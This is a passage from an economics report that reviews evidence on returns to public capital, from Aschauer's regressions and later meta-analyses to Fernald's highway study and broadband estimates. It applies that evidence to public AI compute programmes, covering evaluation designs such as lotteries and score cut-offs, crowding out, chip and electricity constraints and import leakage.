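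Pereira and Flores de Frutos used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which past values of every variable help to predict each one. Their four variables were output, employment, private capital and public capital, all in first differences. They predicted each year's public capital from past values and subtracted the prediction, which removed the government's usual reaction to the economy. They treated the remainder as a change that the economy had not caused, and traced how all four variables responded over the following years.

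Private capital also rose, and it stayed higher. The 0.63 therefore includes the output of the additional factories and machines that firms bought in response, whereas θ holds private capital and labour fixed. Ramey used her model to work out how the two are related:

total elasticity = 0.043 + 1.49·θ

The small constant is there because people in her model feel poorer when they pay for public investment, so they work more even if the investment is useless. A total elasticity of 0.63 then corresponds to a θ of 0.39, which is Aschauer's estimate.

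The difference affects the calculated return. The formula that turned Aschauer's θ into 70 cents a year for each dollar would turn 0.63 into about $1.13, but it leaves out what firms paid for the extra private capital. The same mistake is easy to make with a co-financed gigafactory. If public money covers a third of the cost, crediting it with all the benefits triples the apparent return.

The agreement with Aschauer is the best evidence that his estimate reflected more than a shared trend. But this evidence holds only if the unpredicted part of public investment was independent of the economy's prospects. The same pattern would appear if governments invested because they expected growth for reasons not reflected in past output, employment or capital.

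An earlier version of the research, Flores de Frutos and Pereira's *Public Capital and Aggregate Growth in the United States*, shows how much the results depend on such assumptions. They used 34 annual observations and found reverse causality directly, since public capital grew faster after years of faster output growth. They estimated a total elasticity of 0.99. They also showed that one set of estimates was compatible with two different production functions. Public capital drops out of the long-run production function if output helps to determine employment within the year, but has an elasticity of 0.54 if employment helps to determine output. They could not tell from the data which was right. They concluded that economists should stop judging public capital by one coefficient in one equation, and believed its total effect was large in either case.

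### The same two faults in claims about compute

Public computing power is growing so fast that regressing GDP on it could produce a very convincing but spurious result. Suppose that British GDP grows by 1.5% a year, for reasons unrelated to the machines, over the five years in which AIRR completes its planned twentyfold expansion. Regressing the logarithm of GDP on that of computing power would give an elasticity of about 0.025, because the first rises by 0.074 and the second by 3. In the invented country, where GDP is 1,000 times the value of the state's compute, this seemingly modest elasticity implies that each £1 of chips adds £25 to output every year.

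Comparisons between countries avoid the shared trend but not reverse causality. In June 2026 Raffel plotted countries' GDP against the computing power of the roughly 80 publicly available clusters he had found. Larger economies tended to have more computing power. Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States had unusually large amounts for the size of their economies. Raffel used the plot to show how much each country invests in AI research, and did not claim that the clusters had raised any country's GDP.

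A plot like this can show which governments buy more compute than others of similar means, but it cannot show the economic return on those purchases. Both axes measure totals, so more populous countries will tend to rank higher on both. Dividing by population would remove the effect of size, but rich countries would still be able to afford more chips per person. A machine's location is also a poor guide to who uses it, since Finland's LUMI serves researchers in other European countries too.

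Canada's position on the plot illustrates the problem. Raffel calculated that its planned spending could add 22.5 exaFLOPS and move it from the main trend up to the group with unusually large clusters. It would move as soon as the machine was switched on, before any researcher had used it. A second plot some years later would let an analyst compare each country with itself, as fixed effects do, but the governments buying the most compute would still be those that expect AI to transform their economies.

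Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, reportedly said that compute will drive national growth. This is a prediction, so no existing data can confirm it. Brockman may know a good deal about what the chips can do, but he may also have an interest in governments buying more of them, because his company needs enormous amounts of computing power. Even if the prediction comes true, that won't show that the state should own the chips, because firms could rent theirs from private suppliers at home or abroad. A future correlation between compute and growth wouldn't show that compute caused the growth, since growing economies will buy more compute whatever its effects. Researchers could test the prediction if some countries or firms get more compute for reasons unrelated to their prospects, by checking whether they do better afterwards.

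Selecting users within a country creates the same bias that Ramey built into her simulation. Reviewers are supposed to give computing time to the strongest projects. If they do, users will publish more and found more companies than unsuccessful applicants, even if the computing time makes no difference. Estimates of the spillovers from research spending have a similar problem, because funders favour fields and firms with good prospects.

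### Designs that could identify an effect

To separate the effect of compute from the prospects of its users, researchers need cases in which something other than those prospects decided who got it. Economists have found such cases in American roads. Several studies of highway spending relied on the formulas the federal government uses to divide grants among states, and John Fernald compared industries that use roads heavily with those that do not. Public compute offers better opportunities for such studies because agencies allocate it project by project and keep records.

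Suppose reviewers score applications out of 100 and the machine has room for everyone with at least 70. A project that scored 71 is probably no better than one that scored 69, but only the first gets access. If publications or sales jump at 70 and nowhere else, access is the likely cause. This works only if reviewers do not raise favoured applicants' scores to get them in, which an analyst can check by looking for a suspicious cluster of scores just above the cut-off. The method measures the effect of access only on borderline projects. This is useful to a government considering a larger machine, because those are the projects that extra capacity would admit.

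When a machine is oversubscribed, the agency can set a minimum standard and draw winners at random from the applicants who meet it. Winners and losers will then be alike on average, even in ambition and talent, which analysts cannot measure well. AIRR could run such a lottery for small companies. The study must keep following the losers, because many will find chips elsewhere. If winners use 18,000 hours on average and losers rent 10,000, any difference in their results comes from the 8,000 extra hours and whatever money the winners saved. That difference is the programme's real effect, and comparing users with people who had no chips at all would exaggerate it.

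If machines open in different years, an analyst can compare researchers who have just gained access with those who will gain it later. The two groups' outcomes should have followed similar trends before the first opening. The comparison is harder than it would be for roads because a researcher in Edinburgh can use a computer in Bristol, so the analyst should group researchers by eligibility rather than distance. The design is also weak for the EU's gigafactories, because there will be few of them and their sites will depend partly on where companies and governments already expect demand.

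All three designs estimate how much better one group does than another. Ramey points out that comparisons between American states cannot detect an effect that all states share, and may count business that one state takes from another as a gain. A lottery could also overstate the gain if the winners got papers or customers that the losers would otherwise have had.

The effect of compute is hard to detect in a small sample because project results vary widely, with a few succeeding spectacularly and many producing little. If the standard deviation of results is as large as their average, a lottery needs about 390 winners and 390 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, or about 63 of each for a 50% improvement. A study based on a cut-off needs more. The official evaluation of AIRR covered 414 projects, so even a perfectly designed experiment of that size could miss an effect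 that would justify the cost.

A search for studies from 2024 to 2026 found none that used a cut-off, a lottery or staggered openings to measure how access to AI computing affects researchers or firms. Some may exist, particularly inside government, but forecasters do not yet have a causal estimate from which to take an elasticity or an additionality rate. Agencies could begin to fill the gap cheaply by keeping the scores of rejected applicants and tracking what those applicants publish, sell and spend on computing elsewhere.

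## What remained after the corrections

The remedies of the early 1990s removed most of Aschauer's effect, but economists went on to publish hundreds of estimates for different countries, periods and kinds of infrastructure, and most were positive. *What Have We Learned from Three Decades of Research on the Productivity* (Bom and Ligthart, 2014) is a meta-analysis, which treats each published estimate as one observation and looks for patterns among them. It covers 578 estimates from 68 studies for 1983 to 2008. Bom and Ligthart put the output elasticity of capital supplied by central government at 0.083 in the short run and 0.122 in the long run. They found core infrastructure supplied by regional and local governments to be almost twice as productive, with a long-run elasticity that Ramey gives as 0.19. The average across all types was 0.106, about a quarter of Aschauer's 0.39.

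### Correcting for results that nobody published

These figures are already corrected for publication bias, the distortion that arises when large or statistically significant estimates are more likely to be published. Journals may reject weak results, or researchers may never submit them.

This kind of selection can be detected because it inflates imprecise estimates more than precise ones. By convention, an estimate is significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it from the true value. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.08. A study with a standard error of 0.02 needs an estimate of only 0.04 to be significant, so its result usually will be. A study with a standard error of 0.10 needs an estimate of 0.20, so its result will be significant only if chance has made the estimate far too high. If every study were published, the imprecise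 estimates would scatter widely around 0.08 but still average 0.08, whereas they will average much more if only significant results are published.

A meta-regression looks for this pattern by fitting an equation such as

estimate = θ₀ + δ × standard error + random error

If δ is zero, imprecise studies find the same average effect as precise ones, and there is no sign of selection. If δ is positive, θ₀ is the better estimate of the true elasticity, because it is the equation's prediction for a perfectly precise study, whose result would not depend on chance.

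*How Productive Is Public Capital?* (Bom and Ligthart, 2008), an earlier version of the analysis, used one estimate from each of 76 studies. The estimates ranged from −0.175 to 0.917, with a simple average of 0.193. Giving more weight to precise studies reduced the average to 0.152, and correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.081. The value of δ was about 2.1, so positive estimates tended to exceed the corrected elasticity by about two standard errors, roughly the margin needed for statistical significance. The few negative estimates were too low by a similar amount.

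The test cannot separate selection from other reasons imprecise studies might find larger effects. Many early studies used short national time series, which gave imprecise results and were prone to shared trends. When Bom and Ligthart allowed for differences in data and method, δ fell to about 1.5, but the corrected elasticity hardly changed. In that version, studies that did not address the risk of a spurious regression reported elasticities about 0.12 higher than otherwise similar studies.

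A meta-regression cannot remove an error that most of its studies share. If governments everywhere build more as they grow richer, precise and imprecise studies will both overstate the effect. Bom and Ligthart cite a study of American states by Baltagi and Pinnoi in which correcting for reverse causality lowered the elasticity from 0.16 to 0.02. The corrected averages may therefore still be too high.

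Other meta-analyses give broadly similar results for public capital as a whole. *The productivity of public capital* (Ligthart and Martin Suarez) found an elasticity of 0.14, against a simple average of 0.20. *Is Public Capital Productive?* (2017) covers almost 2,000 estimates from 145 papers and gives 0.13 in the short run and 0.16 in the long run. The World Bank's *The Impact of Infrastructure on Development Outcomes* (Foster, Gorgulu and colleagues, 2023) looked at transport, energy and digital infrastructure separately and at many outcomes besides output. It also found significant publication bias, and most of its average elasticities were between zero and 0.06. However, many newer studies measure infrastructure in physical units, such as kilometres of road, and Foster and her colleagues warn that a lower elasticity in such studies need not mean a lower return on the money spent.

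Few of the underlying studies would satisfy a strict evaluator. *Transport Investment and Economic Growth Elasticities* (2026), a review by the consultancy CEPA for the UK's transport department, found 591 papers and kept 25. It included only European research published since 2010, so it dropped many papers for reasons unrelated to quality. But among the 173 read in full, weak methods were the most common reason for rejection.

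### About 22 cents a year, with a wide margin

If public capital was worth about 56% of a year's private output, Aschauer's elasticity implied a return of 70 cents a year on each dollar of public capital. At the same ratio, the newer elasticities imply much lower returns.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra output per year from $1 more |
|---|---|---|
| Aschauer's 1989 regression | 0.39 | $0.70 |
| 2017 meta-analysis, long run | 0.16 | $0.29 |
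| 2014 meta-analysis, long run | 0.122 | $0.22 |
| 2014 meta-analysis, short run | 0.083 | $0.15 |
| Low end of Ramey's range | 0.065 | $0.12 |

A return of 22 cents is believable. It is close to the 21% to 29% that Aaron calculated for private capital, and it leaves about 18 cents after depreciation of roughly 4% a year, the rate in Ramey's model. Such an investment would take several years to pay for itself, and the extra tax revenue alone would not cover its cost for a long time.

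The remaining uncertainty matters a great deal for policy. Ramey concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.065 and 0.12. In her model, the best stock of public capital would be 81% of GDP at the bottom of that range and 150% at the top. The American stock, excluding defence, was 64% of GDP in 2018, so on these estimates the country should have had anywhere from about a quarter more public capital to more than twice as much. Ramey considers the model too simple to settle the question, partly because it ignores the harm done by the taxes that pay for the investment.

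The estimate for core infrastructure is harder to believe, even though 0.19 is only half of Aschauer's elasticity. By Aschauer's figures, American core infrastructure was worth only 22% of GNP in 1990, or about 27.5% of business output if business produced four-fifths of GNP. Dividing 0.19 by 0.275 gives a return of 69 cents a year on each dollar invested, almost exactly the return that Gramlich found implausible in 1994. One possible reason for such a high figure is that when an equation includes roads and pipes but leaves out other public capital, the estimate for roads and pipes picks up some of the other capital's effect. Another is that countries earned a high return on the core infrastructure they had already built, but would earn less on the next project. Research on American roads supports the second explanation.

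### What the interstate highways did for industries with trucks

John Fernald's *Roads to Prosperity?* (1997) avoids the main weaknesses of national data by comparing industries. It follows the productivity of 29 American industries from 1953 to 1989, while the country built most of its interstate highways and then largely stopped. Nobody had recorded how much each industry used the roads, so Fernald estimated it from the industry's vehicles. If roads raise productivity, a new highway should help a haulage company more than a bank.

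In its simplest form, his equation is

industry's productivity growth − average productivity growth = φ × (industry's vehicle share − average vehicle share) × growth in roads + random error

An industry's vehicle share, the cost of its own trucks and cars as a share of its output, averaged 1.6%. Fernald estimated φ at about 22, more than six times its standard error.

Before 1973 the stock of roads grew by 4% a year. In an industry whose vehicle share was one percentage point above average, productivity should therefore have grown faster than average by 22 × 0.01 × 4%, or 0.88 percentage points a year. After 1973 roads grew by only 1% a year, which should have reduced this advantage by 0.66 points, to 0.22. In a simple comparison of industries before and after 1973, productivity growth slowed by almost the same amount, an additional 0.63 points for each extra percentage point of vehicle share.

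This is much better evidence of causation than Aschauer's regression. A shared trend would not explain why industries with many trucks pulled ahead of the others, and neither would governments building more roads whenever the whole economy did well. Fernald also considered the oil shocks of the 1970s, which could have hurt industries with many vehicles at the same time as road building slowed, but his results changed little when he allowed oil prices to affect each industry differently. Governments might still have built roads specifically to help growing industries that relied on trucks, but he found a strong effect even within manufacturing, where most industries have few vehicles.

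The method can measure only relative gains. Subtracting the average removes the government's response to general prosperity, but it also removes any benefit that all industries share equally. Fernald therefore needed further assumptions to estimate the total effect, chiefly that an industry's gain from roads is proportional to its vehicle share, so that an industry without vehicles gains nothing directly. Under these assumptions, the elasticity of output with respect to roads is φ times the average vehicle share, or 22 × 0.016 ≈ 0.35.

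This is close to Aschauer's figure, and it applies to roads alone. The road stock was worth only about a quarter of business output, so Fernald's estimate implies a return of more than 130% a year. To bring the return down to a tenth of that, the country would have needed ten times as many roads, worth nearly $12 trillion. Fernald, like Aschauer's critics, did not believe the implied return. But he concluded that the mistake was applying the estimate to an additional road, and that the average return on the roads already built could well have been that high.

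Suppose a first highway between two cities costs $100 million and raises output by $50 million a year. A second one beside it costs the same and adds $6 million, mostly by relieving traffic at busy times. The average return on the two is 28%, and a study of the years in which the government built the first would find 50%. Someone deciding whether to build the second needs to know its own return, which is 6%. The standard production function does not capture this difference because its marginal product, θ·Y/G, is always θ times the average output per dollar of public capital. The return in that function falls only when public capital grows relative to output, so the function cannot represent a drop that occurs because the network is complete.

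Fernald checked for such a change by letting φ take a different value after 1973, when the interstate system was largely finished. The later value was lower in all four of the industry groupings he tried. In his main grouping, he could not distinguish the return on new roads after 1973 from an ordinary return, or from zero. More driving had no detectable effect on other road users before 1973, but afterwards it reduced the value of the roads to them. In the abstract of the published article, *Roads to Prosperity?* (Fernald 1999), he interprets his results to mean that the interstate system was highly productive but a second one would not be.

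The evidence for a high return before 1973 is much stronger than the evidence for an ordinary return afterwards. Road growth barely varied in the later period, so the estimates for it are very imprecise. For the later return, Fernald relied partly on the logic of networks and partly on cost-benefit studies, which the Congressional Budget Office had summarised as showing returns of 10% to 20% on new urban highways. Aschauer dismissed the estimates from such studies as too low in 1993, but they may have been about right for new roads in a country that already has a network.

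### Highway grants after the network was built

Later evidence on American roads comes from the formulas Congress uses to divide highway money among the states. The formulas use road statistics that are several years old, so a state does not get a bigger grant because its economy is doing well this year. In *Roads to Prosperity or Bridges to Nowhere?*, Leduc and Wilson (2013) used this lag to measure the effect of grants from the 1990s onwards. States can predict much of what they will get and may start spending early, so Leduc and Wilson looked only at surprises, meaning revisions to the forecast of a state's current and future grants.

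*Highway Grants* (Leduc and Wilson, 2012), a summary for general readers, reports that a state's output rises for a year or two after such a surprise, falls back, and rises sharply six to eight years later. Leduc and Wilson attribute the early rise to the spending itself and the later one to the finished roads. According to Ramey, their preferred estimates of the ten-year multiplier are just under 2, so a dollar of grants added nearly two dollars to the state's output over a decade. This ten-year total is compatible with a modest annual return. An asset that produced 22 cents in its first year and then lost 4% of its value annually would produce $1.84 over the same period.

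Like other comparisons between states, this one measures only a relative effect. It leaves out the taxes that every state pays towards the grant, and it can count business taken from a neighbour as a gain. States may also add their own money. In a 2017 study of the 2009 stimulus programme, Leduc and Wilson found that each federal dollar raised total highway spending by $2.30. If earlier grants had the same effect, output rose by less than one dollar for each dollar that governments spent on roads. But Ramey found no extra state spending in the 2009 data after controlling for population, so the size of this correction is uncertain.

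### Telephones and broadband

Telecommunications networks resemble compute more than roads do. Their equipment goes out of date, private companies own much of it, and its value depends on what users do with it. They also raise the same problem of reverse causality, because people buy more telephones as they get richer.

In *Telecommunications Infrastructure and Economic Development* (2001), the economists Lars-Hendrik Röller and Leonard Waverman tried to separate the effect of telephones on output from the effect of income on demand for telephones, using data on 21 OECD countries over twenty years. They estimated a production function together with equations for the demand for telephone lines, the supply of investment, and the number of lines that investment produced. The demand equation was meant to account for the effect of income, so that the production function could isolate the effect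 of telephones. They found a positive effect on output, which was larger in countries that had reached a critical mass of about 40 lines per 100 people, or close to one in every home.

A threshold like this reverses part of Fernald's lesson. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, so a country may gain relatively little from its early lines and much more from later ones, until nearly everyone is connected. A return measured halfway through would underestimate the gains to come, while one measured during the fastest growth would overestimate the value of lines added afterwards.

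The best-known estimate for broadband comes from *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (2011), by Nina Czernich and three co-authors. They predicted how far broadband could spread in OECD countries from the existing telephone and cable television networks, which predate broadband and so cannot have resulted from its economic effects. They found that an extra 10 percentage points of broadband penetration raised annual growth in GDP per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points between 1996 and 2007.

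The effect is suspiciously large. It implies that a country going from no broadband to 30 subscriptions per 100 people would grow 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points faster every year, and growth in rich countries did not rise by nearly that much. Countries with extensive cable and telephone networks may also have adopted computers and other technology sooner, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes the effects of that technology to broadband. The wider literature that Foster and colleagues reviewed, with more than 200 estimates for digital infrastructure, points to smaller effects. They found larger average elasticities in developing countries than in rich ones, and some of the largest in studies of individual firms and households.

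### A first cluster, a tenth and a duplicate

A return measured on a country's existing AI machines is an average, like the return on the interstate highways. Even a perfect evaluation of what users achieved with the UK's existing public machines would be little help in estimating the value of expanding them twentyfold, because the users, projects and alternatives will be different.

Suppose an hour on a state-owned chip costs £2 to provide, and anyone can rent a similar chip for the same price. A genetics laboratory cannot afford to rent, and its project would produce benefits worth £12 an hour, so giving it time returns £6 for every £1 spent. Much further down the queue, another laboratory that cannot afford to rent has a project worth £2.20 an hour, which returns only £1.10 for every £1. A third laboratory also has a project worth £12 an hour, but would have rented chips if the state had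 not provided them. The country therefore saves £2 of rent for the £2 it spent, a return of £1 for every £1. An evaluator who asks users about their results will record the same £12 for the first and third laboratories.

A country's first usable cluster can accept the best projects proposed by researchers who have no other access to compute, so many of its users may be like the genetics laboratory. By the tenth cluster, reviewers will be accepting weaker projects unless demand has grown as fast as supply. A cluster that mainly replaces rented chips is worth little more than the rent it saves, even if the research done on it is excellent.

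Early returns are plausibly high where researchers' access to compute is rationed. University groups often cannot rent large numbers of chips, and nobody will lend them the money because the benefits of published research go mostly to other people. If Technopolis is right that national programmes meet only about 15% of British demand for advanced compute, many good projects may be waiting. Training a large model can also require hundreds or thousands of closely linked chips at once, so a machine slightly too small may be useless for the job, and enlarging it could be worth far more than its average return suggests. The interstate system was eventually finished, but the size of machine needed for leading research keeps growing, so a country could face a "first cluster" decision more than once.

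The first objection is that a queue for free computing time does not show that the missing hours are worth £2 each, because researchers will ask for more of anything that is free. If reviewers choose well, the projects they reject are also worth less on average than the ones they accept, so multiplying the successes of current users by the length of the queue will exaggerate the gain. Rationing is less severe than it looks if applicants can use a machine abroad or pay for a smaller experiment, whereas a town without a road has no such options. Chips also differ from telephones in that they do not gain value just because more people have them. They need skilled staff, data and software, and a country that lacks these may get little from its first cluster.

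Evidence from poorer countries, where public capital is scarcest, is mixed on whether scarcity means high returns. Ramey cites a 2019 study by Izquierdo and colleagues that found very high multipliers in countries with little public capital. But she also cites a 2019 survey by Henry and Gardner, which found that road and electricity projects earned enough to justify their cost in only a minority of countries. Countries sometimes have little infrastructure because they lack the other things that make it useful.

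An agency could find out which case applies by offering some successful applicants a choice between computing time and the money it costs to provide. Those who choose the computing time probably value it at more than its cost. Those who take the money and rent chips could have done the work without a state machine. If many spend the money on researchers or data, they lacked those more than compute.

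## What public spending on compute displaces

Government spending on AI compute takes money, chips and electricity from other uses, whether researchers receive computing time or cash. Crowding out is the fall in other spending or activity that public investment causes by using the same money or resources. Crowding in is the rise in other investment that occurs when public investment makes it more worthwhile, as a motorway junction does for a warehouse. A forecast that counts only what a machine's users achieve leaves out both effects.

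### Taxes and borrowing

A government that borrows competes with firms for people's savings. Aschauer (1988), in *Does Public Capital Crowd Out Private Capital?*, gives the traditional formula for an economy with no idle workers or factories. Government borrowing pushes up interest rates until firms and households have cut their own spending by the same amount. The share of the cut that falls on private investment is

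i_r ÷ (i_r + c_r)

where i_r measures how strongly private investment responds to interest rates and c_r how strongly consumption does. If a one-point rise in rates cuts investment by £3 billion and consumption by £1 billion, each £1 of public borrowing displaces 75p of private investment. The loss is smaller in a recession, when output can rise instead. It is also smaller in a country that can borrow abroad, though that country will owe interest to foreigners.

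Eventually the government also has to stabilise its debt. *Government investment and fiscal stimulus* (Leeper, Walker and Yang, 2010) compares two methods of doing so, using a model fitted to American data from 1960 to 2008. The first is to cut payments to households by a lump sum, which does not depend on earnings and so gives nobody a reason to work or invest less. The second is the mix of measures that American governments had used, which included higher taxes on income from capital and work. The table gives the long-run multipliers, which are the discounted change in output or private investment per discounted dollar of public investment, if the new public capital is ready within a quarter.

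| Output elasticity of public capital | Output, lump-sum method | Output, actual mix | Private investment, actual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.39 | −0.35 |
| 0.10 | 1.39 | 1.14 | −0.17 |

Because output here includes the public investment itself, a multiplier of 0.39 means that when the government invests an extra dollar, other spending falls by a total of 61 cents. Private investment falls by 35 cents and household consumption by 7, which leaves 19 cents of cuts to the government's day-to-day spending. The multiplier estimate is imprecise, with a 90% range of 0.01 to 0.65.

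Ramey cites the multiplier's drop from 0.93 to 0.39 to show how much harm taxes can do, but both figures assume an elasticity of 0.05, below the 0.065 to 0.12 she considers likely. At an elasticity of 0.10, taxes reduce the multiplier by only about a fifth. The investment's productivity therefore matters more than how the government pays for it, although private investment falls in both cases.

Evaluators of single projects usually account for the harm from taxes with the marginal cost of public funds, the total cost to society of raising one more unit of tax revenue. Progress Ireland's *When is public spending worth it?* explains that €1 of tax almost always costs more than €1, because people work less when the state taxes their income, or move less often when it taxes house purchases. Suppose a small tax rise would bring in £1 if nobody reacted, but brings in only 80p because some people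 work less. Taxpayers are still about £1 worse off, since the people who cut their hours had gained little from the last hours they worked. Raising £1 therefore costs society about £1.25.

Economists commonly assume that each pound raised in tax costs society about £1.30, though values from £1.10 to £1.50 are in use. The right figure depends on which tax the government would raise. Johansson and Kriström (2025), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, point out that some taxes exist partly to reduce a problem, such as greenhouse gas emissions. Raising a pound from such a tax can cost society less than a pound.

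The hypothetical £100 million machine from earlier had benefits worth £181 million, or £1.81 for every £1 spent. If each pound of tax costs society £1.30, the machine costs society £130 million, and the benefits fall to £1.39 for every £1 of cost. If each pound of tax costs £1.50, they fall to £1.21.

This correction is too large if the extra output is taxable. The treasury was expected to get back £63 million in tax, so other taxes would need to raise only £37 million. The additional harm is then 30% of £37 million, or about £11 million, and the ratio is £1.63. However, the treasury gets this money only if the forecast of extra output is right, and some benefits, such as better health, bring in little tax. An analyst who takes a multiplier from a model like that of Leeper and colleagues would count the harm from taxes twice by also scaling up the cost, because the model already includes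 that harm.

Many governments cannot easily raise more money, so spending on compute displaces other public spending. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that high public debt leaves much of the developing world little room for expensive AI policies, and that governments often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. Singh and Sengupta model a government that divides a fixed budget between compute, data, AI models and work on local languages and values. The best division is the one where the last rupee spent on each achieves the same amount. In their model, compute and data also make each other more useful, so a country with many chips and little data might gain more from spending on data than on chips, even if chips are forecast to return more than £1 for every £1 spent.

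### Chips, grid connections and engineers

Public spending increases the total amount of computing equipment only if producers can make more of it. Supply is inelastic when they can't expand output much even at a higher price, as when chip factories are full. A government that buys in such a market mostly gets its chips by outbidding other buyers.

Suppose the world's factories make 1 million AI chips a year, which sell for £30,000 each, and a government orders 10,000. If a 1% price rise leads factories to make 0.25% more chips and other buyers to buy 0.75% fewer, the order raises the price by 1%, to £30,300. Factories make 2,500 more chips, and other buyers get 7,500 fewer. Three-quarters of the government's new computing power would therefore have gone to someone else. The other buyers also pay about £300 million more for the chips they still buy, almost as much as the government pays for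 its whole order.

Foreign buyers bear most of these losses because chips trade on a world market. If British buyers normally take 3% of the chips, they lose about 225 chips and pay £9 million more. Forecasters can reasonably ignore most of the displacement when estimating returns for Britain, but not when estimating returns for the world. Governments that all place large orders in the same year can't ignore it either.

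Electricity is different because the displaced users are nearby. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, Isambard-AI would need about 8 megawatts, which many places could supply. But a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts. Grid companies often allocate connections by queue rather than by price, so later applicants have to wait for new lines.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reviews several cases. Housing projects have been delayed in parts of London where data centres compete for limited electricity capacity. In 2025, Ireland's regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres because fast-growing demand was affecting the security of the power system. Ohio introduced special tariffs so that large users would bear more of the risk of building infrastructure for them. These cases concern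 data centres in general, few of which belong to governments. Marciniak also cautions that using scarce resources does not prove that AI displaces more valuable projects. What a public computer displaces depends on the next project in the queue, which could be a housing estate or a private data centre that would have supplied the same kind of computing power.

Some statistical evidence also indicates that public investment displaces private investment in particular. In a 2020 study described by Ramey, Boehm used data on OECD countries from 2003 to 2016 and found a short-run multiplier of about 0.8 for government consumption but close to zero for government investment. He also found that government investment significantly reduced private investment, and that real interest rates rose in the part of the economy that produces investment goods. His explanation is that buildings and machines last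 so long that a firm loses little by buying them a year later, so firms delay their purchases when the government bids up the price.

AI companies may be less willing to wait, because they expect competitors to get ahead if they do. Their demand would then respond less to price, so a public order would displace fewer chips but raise the price more. In the example above, if a 1% higher price delayed only 0.25% of other buyers' demand, the order would displace 5,000 chips and raise the price by 2%.

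Skilled staff are also hard to replace quickly. If a public computing centre hires fifty engineers who would otherwise have built clusters for local firms, their work is not an additional benefit to the country. The centre does add a benefit if it trains people who would otherwise have done less valuable work, but that takes years.

### Capacity that firms would have provided

Even if chips and power were plentiful, a public machine could take customers from private suppliers. Suppose it provides 100 million chip hours a year, and its users would otherwise have rented 40 million hours from them. If the suppliers buy that much less capacity, the country gains only 60 million hours. If chips are so scarce that suppliers immediately rent the 40 million hours to other customers, the country gains all 100 million, and the value of the freed hours depends on what the new customers do with them.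 Evaluators can ask users what they would have done without the machine, as London Economics did for ARCHER2, but users don't know how suppliers would have reacted.

With subsidised access, as in India, the state pays part of the rent on chips that companies own, so the scheme depends on private supply. Suppose chips rent for 100 rupees an hour and the state pays 40 of them. Researchers and start-ups who would have rented 600 hours at the full price now rent 1,000. The state spends 40,000 rupees and gets 400 additional hours, so each additional hour costs it 100 rupees, more than the 40-rupee subsidy. If users would have rented 800 hours anyway, each additional hour costs the state 200 rupees.

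When public money pays for computing hours that users would have rented anyway, it makes those users richer, and the only loss to society is the harm caused by the taxes that fund it. But this spending adds no computing, so a forecast that multiplies all 1,000 publicly funded hours by the value of what users do with them will greatly overstate the return.

The calculation also assumes that suppliers have 400 more hours to offer. If they have only 600 hours and cannot get more chips, the rent rises to 140 rupees. Users still pay 100 for the same number of hours, and the whole subsidy goes to the companies that own the chips.

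The IndiaAI Mission's subsidy could increase private investment if suppliers import more chips because they expect more customers. Researchers could test this by comparing how many chips participating suppliers bought with how many similar suppliers outside the scheme bought. This would be a better test than counting the chips that companies have made available to the Mission, since some may already have been in their data centres or on order for other customers.

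### When most of the money goes abroad

Singh and Sengupta note that American firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Much of what governments in other countries spend on compute therefore raises output abroad. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so when a government buys a machine made entirely abroad, the two entries cancel and the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged.

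The hypothetical machine costs £100 million, of which £70 million goes to foreign chip makers. Suppose the government pays for it with a tax that leads households to spend £60 million less and save £40 million less. A quarter of what households no longer buy would have been imported.

| Change in the year of purchase | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Government investment | +£100m |
| Imported chips | −£70m |
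| Household consumption | −£60m |
| Imports that households no longer buy | +£15m |
| Total | −£15m |

GDP falls by £15 million because the tax moves spending from mostly domestic goods to mostly foreign chips. Households cut their domestic purchases by £45 million, and the machine adds only £30 million. The spending multiplier of 0.45 for this machine was positive only because that calculation left out the tax. The calculation also counted further rounds of spending by domestic builders and suppliers. Including further rounds here would make the fall in GDP larger, since the first round already reduces domestic spending.

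The machine can still be a good investment if its chips are imported. The country gets chips worth £70 million for its £70 million, and the benefit-cost ratio depends on what people do with them, wherever they were made. Insisting on domestic chips would raise the multiplier but could easily lower the benefit-cost ratio if they were slower or more expensive. The import share matters when ministers promise jobs and growth from the purchase itself.

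Ownership of a co-financed site affects national income for as long as the site earns profits. If a foreign company owns a data centre, the profits count towards the host country's GDP but are income for the owners abroad. GDP can also rise without any change in the research if researchers who rented chips from American cloud companies switch to a public machine at home, because imports of computing services fall.

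### What interstate highways attracted

The argument that public investment increases, or "crowds in", private investment is based largely on roads. Aschauer thought public investment has two opposite effects on private investment. People who have already decided how much the country should save will invest about a dollar less when the government invests a dollar more. But highways, airports and water systems also make private equipment more productive, which gives firms a reason to buy more of it.

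Reverse causality is a risk here too. *Public and private investment* (Erenburg and Wohar, 1995) found that each kind of investment influenced the other in American data for 1954 to 1989. Public investment tended to be higher when the stock market valued firms highly relative to the cost of their assets. Some apparent crowding in may therefore be governments building more in good times. In the model of Leeper and colleagues, private investment falls overall even when the productivity effect that Aschauer described is included.

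In *Essays on the Effects of Highway Spending* (2020), Leff Yaffe found much clearer evidence that public money can attract other public money. He studied the American interstate highways, whose funding depended partly on where Congress expected growth. To keep those expectations from biasing his estimates, he predicted each state's share of the money from its land area and its 1947 population. He also measured effects from the passage of the laws that announced the funding, because firms and states could react before construction began.

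When Leff Yaffe counted only interstate spending as the cost, each dollar appeared to raise a state's output by $7.47 over fifteen years, relative to other states. When he counted all state and local spending, the figure was $1.81. The difference suggests that total state and local spending rose by about $4 for every interstate dollar, although the $7.47 estimate is so imprecise that the true ratio could be very different. The law required little of this increase. *The Interstate Multiplier* (Leff Yaffe, 2019) explains that the federal government paid 90% of the cost of interstates and states paid 10%. But according to Ramey, states also built roads to connect to the new highways.

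An analyst who divided the benefits by the interstate money alone would therefore have reported a return four times too high. The $1.81 is also a gain relative to other states. For the whole country, the dissertation gives a multiplier of 2.54 in one chapter and 5.2 in another. Like Fernald, Leff Yaffe expects a highway built today to raise productivity less than the original network did.

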